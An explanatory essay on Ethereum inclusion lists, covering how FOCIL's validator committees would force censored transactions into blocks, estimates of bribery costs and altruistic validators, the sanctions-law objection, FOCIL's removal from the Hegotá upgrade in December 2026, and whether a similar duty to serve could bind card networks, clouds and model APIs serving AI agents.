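An inclusion list is a list of pending transactions that the protocol requires the next block to contain. A builder that omits a listed transaction risks losing the whole block, so users depend less on builders' goodwill or on competition between relays. Ethereum's developers chose a design called FOCIL for an upgrade expected in 2027, but on 3 December 2026 they agreed to drop it from that upgrade. Ethereum's neutrality therefore still depends on which companies build its blocks and which transactions they refuse.

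### From one proposer's list to a committee's

Mike Neuder, Vitalik Buterin and colleagues suggested in *EIP-7547* (2023) that each validator who proposes a block should list up to 16 transactions for the next proposer's block. If a listed transaction appeared in neither the current block nor the next, validators would treat the next block as invalid. The simplest design would let proposers write lists for their own blocks, but nearly all proposers sell the right to fill their blocks to builders, and a builder may not want to deal with a proposer who restricts what it can build.

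This design depends heavily on one validator. If a list would cost the next proposer money, that proposer can pay the current proposer to publish an empty one. Neuder and colleagues acknowledge this and think similar deals are likely under any design. A proposer who doesn't care about censorship might leave the list empty without being paid. The proposal's official page now labels it "stagnant".

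A committee is harder to bribe, because one member who lists a transaction can be enough to force it in. *Fork-Choice enforced Inclusion Lists (FOCIL)* (Thomas Thiery, Barnabé Monnot and colleagues, June 2024) describes a committee design. The lists are part of the fork choice, the rule by which validators decide which chain of blocks to build on, so a builder can't opt out of them. Thiery, D'Amato and colleagues published the formal specification, *EIP-7805*, that November.

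### How FOCIL works

Suppose that builders refuse to carry a payment from Alice. Under FOCIL, she could still get it into a block as follows:

1. In the first 8 seconds of a 12-second slot, 16 randomly chosen validators each write a list of pending transactions from their own copy of the mempool. A list can take up 8 KiB, enough for roughly 70 simple payments. Each member signs its list and broadcasts it. One of them lists Alice's payment.
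2. The other validators collect these lists until second 9. Lists that arrive later don't count. If a member sends out two different lists, everyone ignores both.
3. The builder of the next block has until second 11 to collect the lists and add any missing transactions. The two extra seconds make it likely that the builder has seen every list the voters will check.
4. When the next slot begins, the proposer publishes the block.
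5. Four seconds later, the voters look for listed transactions that the block omits. They accept an omission if the block has no room for the transaction, or if the transaction is no longer valid, for example because Alice has spent the money elsewhere. Otherwise they don't vote for the block, and without their votes it can't become part of the chain.

For example, suppose a block has room for 100 units of computing work and the builder has used 70. If the builder leaves out a payment from Alice that needs 20 units, and she still has the money, the voters reject the block. If the payment needs 40 units, they accept the omission because the payment would not fit.

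The builder decides where in the block a listed transaction goes. A payment works equally well at the end, but a trade might not, because earlier trades in the same block may have moved the price.

*EIP-7547* reserved a separate allowance of computing work for its list, and Neuder and colleagues noted that a proposer could auction places on such a list when blocks were full. FOCIL reserves no block space for its lists, so its committee members have less to sell.

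### How many validators would list an unwanted transaction?

FOCIL doesn't pay committee members for their lists. Thiery and colleagues thought a payment system would add too much complexity, and they rely on altruism because one willing member is enough. If a share *p* of all validators would list a transaction, all 16 committee members fail to list it with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁶, so at least one lists it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶.

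Each block has a new committee, so a transaction that one committee leaves out gets another chance 12 seconds later. The table gives the average wait if every builder refuses the transaction until a list forces them to include it.

| Share of validators who would list it | Chance that a committee contains one | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.99% | 12 seconds |
| 10% | 81% | 15 seconds |
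| 8.7% | 77% | 16 seconds |
| 1.55% | 22% | 54 seconds |
| 0.41% | 6% | 3 minutes |

The shares in the last three rows come from Spiesberger and colleagues, who tried to measure how many validators put fairness and decentralisation ahead of income. In 2025, 8.7% of blocks did not come through a relay, so one might guess that 8.7% of validators are altruistic. To check, Spiesberger and colleagues took the 1,108,992 validators that proposed a block that year and removed those that showed signs of seeking extra profit:

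- They first removed every validator that had taken even one block from a relay, which left 5.5%.
- They then removed validators whose fees went to the same address as those of a validator already removed, because one operator probably controls both. This left 1.59%.
- Removing validators whose fee address had also been named to receive a builder's payment left 1.55%, or 17,144 validators.
- Two stricter tests removed validators that had included a transaction nobody had seen in public, and then those that hadn't ordered their transactions strictly by tip. Only 0.41% passed both.

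The true share of altruists is estimated to be between 0.41% and 1.55%. Even at the upper figure, a committee would need more than 100 members to have an 80% chance of including one. But each member of a committee that large would have less influence over the block.

This estimate may be too pessimistic about FOCIL. Taking the highest bid for a block is lawful and normal, and a validator that does so might still refuse a bribe to suppress a stranger's payment. Spiesberger and colleagues assume it would accept any bribe, however small. They also count validators in the staking pool Lido as profit-seekers if any of the pool's operators is one, but Lido's contributors publicly supported FOCIL.

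The low figures also apply only when someone is offering bribes. Without a bribe, a validator has no financial reason to leave anything off its list. Most validators whose blocks excluded Tornado Cash transactions in 2022 had taken those blocks from relays that filtered, and had not chosen to filter themselves. Under FOCIL, a validator's own software would write its list, and would probably include sanctioned transactions unless somebody added a filter. Even if 60% of validators added a filter, a committee would have a 99.97% chance of including at least one member without one. FOCIL would therefore probably work much better against sanctions filtering than against bribery.

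### What it would cost to bribe a committee

Spiesberger and Hartenstein estimated how much an attacker would have to pay to keep an ordinary transaction out of Ethereum's blocks. They assumed that there are no altruists and that the attacker pays bribes through a smart contract. The estimates are for a transaction with the median tip in late 2025.

| Design | Who decides what must be included | One block | Ten blocks |
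|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum today | Nobody; the builder is free to choose | €0.10 | €1 |
| A forward list like *EIP-7547* | One proposer | €0.11 | €1.10 |
| FOCIL | 16 committee members | Up to €1.54 | Up to €15.40 |
| Multiple concurrent proposers | 16 proposers, each filling part of the block | Up to €1.60 | Up to €16 |
| AUCIL | 32 committee members, who compete for rewards in an auction | Up to €3.30 | Up to €33 |
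| FairFIL | A fixed rule, checked by about 30,000 voters | €0.10 | About €141 |

FOCIL makes bribery about 15 times as expensive, but the resulting cost of €1.54 is still trivial to an attacker who wants to keep a rival's bid out of a valuable auction.

A few altruistic validators would stop a longer attack, though. If 1.55% of validators refused bribes, the chance of ten committees in a row containing none of them would be about 8%. For all the committees over ten minutes, the chance would be about four in a million. FOCIL could therefore fail to protect a bid that must arrive within seconds, but it would work well for a payment that can wait a few minutes.

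FairFIL, Spiesberger and Hartenstein's own design, works without altruists. A builder may leave out any transaction for one block, but it must publish a list of everything it omitted that a simple tip-based rule would have included. Voters use their own mempools to work out what should be on the list, and they reject the block if anything is missing. The next builder must include everything on the list or lose its block too. Delaying a transaction by one block costs the same as it does today, but delaying it longer requires compensating builders for the blocks they lose.

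Spiesberger and Hartenstein ran FairFIL on 214,600 real blocks from September 2025. The list would have been empty for 62% of them. The median non-empty list took up 0.1% of the next block's capacity, and no list took more than 0.4 seconds to build. FairFIL requires voters to have nearly identical mempools, since otherwise they might reject an honest builder's block. Spiesberger and Hartenstein found that mempools were consistent enough in practice, but they haven't tested the design on a live network where people were trying to exploit it.

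*Price of Censorship* analyses multiple concurrent proposers in more detail and compares the attacker's expected cost with the fee the user expects to pay. With a single proposer, the attacker pays about 9% as much as the user, because the bribe has to match only the tip, and most of the user's fee is the base fee, which the protocol destroys. With 49 proposers, the attacker pays about 2.5 times as much.

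That result depends on how the proposers are paid. In the version that performed best, a proposer earns a transaction's tip only if no other proposer includes the same transaction. If most proposers take a bribe to leave a transaction out, the others have a better chance of earning its tip. But some transactions appear more than once, which wastes space in the block. The analysis also assumes that proposers don't collude.

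### Gaps that FOCIL's supporters acknowledge

*Hegotá Headliner Proposal*, a forum post arguing for FOCIL, acknowledges that it would not cover blobs, the large packets of temporary data that cheaper "layer 2" networks use to record their activity on Ethereum. A builder could therefore delay a layer 2 network's data even if it had to include ordinary payments.

FOCIL is also unsuitable for transactions that must stay private until they are in a block. For example, a trader who has spotted a price difference between two exchanges doesn't want others to see the trade and make it first. Putting the trade on an inclusion list would publish it. The post suggests that encrypted transactions could solve this later.

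A proposer can escape the rule by skipping its turn, but then it loses the income from the block. A builder can also fill the block with arbitrary transactions to leave no room for the listed one. This soon becomes expensive, because the base fee rises by up to 12.5% after each full block. After ten minutes of full blocks, it would be about 360 times its starting level.

The rule also works only if most voters enforce it, since a majority of validators could still keep a transaction out permanently.

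### The legal objection

FOCIL could oblige validators to carry transactions that their government has told them to avoid. Ameen Soleimani, founder of the privacy service Privacy Pools, raises this objection in DL News' *Ethereum devs lock-in controversial censorship resistance proposal for coming Hegota upgrade*. He says about 90% of validators declined to include Tornado Cash transactions after the sanctions, but the transactions still went through because others included them. He argues that the US government might have punished American validators if the protocol had forced them to include the transactions too.

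The 90% figure is higher than the share of filtered blocks that MEV Watch recorded, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. Under FOCIL, an American validator's freedom to exclude sanctioned transactions would depend on its role at the time. As a committee member, it could leave them off its own list. As a proposer, it would have to accept a block containing one if somebody else had listed it, or give up the block. As a voter, it would be expected to help enforce inclusion by rejecting blocks that left the transaction out.

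The supporters DL News quotes mostly talk about FOCIL's benefits and don't answer the legal point. Jihoon Song, an Ethereum Foundation researcher, says that block production is becoming more concentrated as Ethereum grows and that FOCIL would stop the largest companies from censoring. Buterin says FOCIL would help privacy services when combined with another planned change. Tim Clancy, who develops a layer 2 network, has called it the "single most important" proposal for Ethereum.

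In a 2022 paper for the crypto industry, Seira replies more directly that validators never possess or control the tokens whose movements they record. If so, American validators may legally include sanctioned transactions whether or not the protocol forces them to. But no court has decided the question, and under an inclusion list a cautious validator could no longer quietly filter out these transactions. The risk is smaller now that Tornado Cash is off the OFAC list, because few transactions involve the addresses still on it. But OFAC could list another popular service at any time.

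*Price of Censorship* also warns that if some countries require validators to filter transactions and the protocol forbids it, validators may become concentrated in countries without that requirement, which would leave Ethereum more exposed to those countries' governments. With multiple concurrent proposers, by contrast, a proposer could obey its local law by leaving out a transaction, and another could include it and earn the tip.

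### Chosen for an upgrade, then dropped

Developers first considered FOCIL for Glamsterdam, the upgrade that Ethereum is now testing. *FOCIL Prioritization*, a discussion paper that sets out both sides, estimated that including FOCIL would probably delay Glamsterdam by about two months. One argument against including it was that builders rarely refused transactions any more, so users would notice no immediate benefit. Another was that FOCIL and one of Glamsterdam's main features would both change the fork choice, historically the most fragile part of Ethereum's consensus system. Those who wanted FOCIL sooner warned of a small risk that, if postponed, it would never be adopted, because Ethereum's future stakeholders might care less about neutrality.

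In November 2025, developers favoured moving FOCIL to the following upgrade, Hegotá, if they could find a way to credibly commit to it (Ethereum Foundation, *checkpoint 7*, 2025). In February 2026, they scheduled it as Hegotá's main change to the consensus system (Oramas, *Ethereum’s 2026 “Hegota” Upgrade Aims to Hardwire Censorship Resistance with FOCIL*, 2026).

The first test network for FOCIL on Hegotá's code had a target launch date of 31 August 2026. Its plan, *focil-devnet-0 spec*, included running a builder that censors and checking that listed transactions still got through, but said nobody had yet built the tools for this test. In September the Ethereum Foundation's protocol group rated FOCIL "must ship" and, according to The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026), set a target of December 2029 for protecting Ethereum against quantum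 computers. In late November, *Hegotá*, the Ethereum website's guide to the upgrade, still described FOCIL as the upgrade's main feature and gave the second quarter of 2027 as the expected launch date.

The quantum target soon took priority. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by Unchained, says that developers agreed on 3 December to remove FOCIL. Thiery and Song, who had championed FOCIL, led the withdrawal, and all six teams that write Ethereum's transaction-processing software supported it. One developer called FOCIL too complex, and another said the current design wasn't ready. Hegotá will instead focus on letting accounts use signatures that a quantum computer can't forge. Justin Drake, a Foundation researcher, also pointed to possible new attacks on today's signatures that AI models had found, though no AI company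 had confirmed them. The removal still needed formal approval at a meeting the following week.

FOCIL could return in a later upgrade, but it has now missed two. Its supporters had worried mainly about a change in Ethereum's politics or regulation, but the immediate cause of the delay was a more urgent engineering problem. A neutrality rule in the protocol would be harder to change than a company's policy, but developers still have to agree to add it and could later agree to remove it.

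### Refusals that FOCIL wouldn't stop

FOCIL would cover only a transaction's move from the mempool into a block. The company that relays a user's messages to the network could still decline to forward a transaction, and committee members can't list a transaction they never receive.

An inclusion list also can't make a transaction succeed. If an issuer has frozen Alice's stablecoins, her transfer can get into the block but will fail when it runs. If the issuer's freeze and her transfer are both pending, committee members could list both, and the builder would decide which came first. Exchanges could still refuse to convert her money, and a model provider could ban her AI agent.

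In return for this limited protection, Ethereum would give up a possible defence against theft. If an agent stole tokens, builders could no longer delay the transfer while the issuer prepared a freeze. This defence is currently weak, since the two largest builders together, given their share of blocks in August 2026, could have delayed the transfer by only about 35 seconds on average.

### Could clouds, APIs or card networks have a similar duty?

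The closest legal equivalent to an inclusion list is a duty to serve, which requires a business to accept every customer who meets its standard terms. The European Union's open internet rules impose a similar duty on internet providers, and the American order on fair banking pushes banks toward one. A duty to serve AI agents might require a card network to process any agent's payment that met published conditions.

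Those conditions would be hard to write. FOCIL can rely on software because a transaction is valid, even if it is unlawful, as long as its signature is correct, the sender has enough money and the sender hasn't already used its serial number. A card network could use a similar test and carry any payment from a signed agent with enough money in its account. But the phisher's payment for the web address of a fake bank page would pass too. If the test were whether the payment is lawful, someone would have to judge that, and the network would regain much of its discretion.

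Enforcement would also be much slower. If an Ethereum builder ignores a list, the voters reject its block and another builder gets a chance 12 seconds later. No committee can make a model provider's servers answer a request, so a court or regulator would have to order the company to serve the customer, or fine it for refusing, which can take months. Even with a contract to rely on, WikiLeaks' payment partner in Iceland needed 21 months to win.

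A duty to serve makes most sense for basic payments and hosting, and least for model APIs. Card networks mostly pass on instructions that someone else has written, much as validators do. A cloud provider that rents out an ordinary server is in a similar position, although it can cause more harm by continuing to host an attack. A model provider, however, would have to write a phishing email itself. Its customers also need the protection less, because they can often switch to another model.

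Any such duty would also have to protect the company from liability for what it carries. Otherwise the company could be penalised both for serving criminals and for refusing honest customers. Soleimani objects to FOCIL for a similar reason, since the protocol would penalise validators for leaving out transactions that the government might penalise them for including.

FairFIL's disclosure rule might be easier to copy than FOCIL's duty to include, because it lets an operator refuse a transaction as long as it discloses the refusal. A law could require a card network to report every refusal of an agent's payment to an independent body within a day. The agent's owner would keep a signed and dated copy of each request, with proof that the network had received it. If the owner produced these records for a payment that the network had neither carried nor reported refusing, the network would pay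 a fixed fine. The independent body would not have to decide whether the payment was lawful.

The reports would reveal what people buy, so the body would have to keep the details confidential and publish only totals. The network could still refuse the purchasing agent of every bookshop in the country, as long as it reported each refusal. But the bookshops could find out that it was refusing all of them, and use the published totals to complain to a regulator or choose a competing network.
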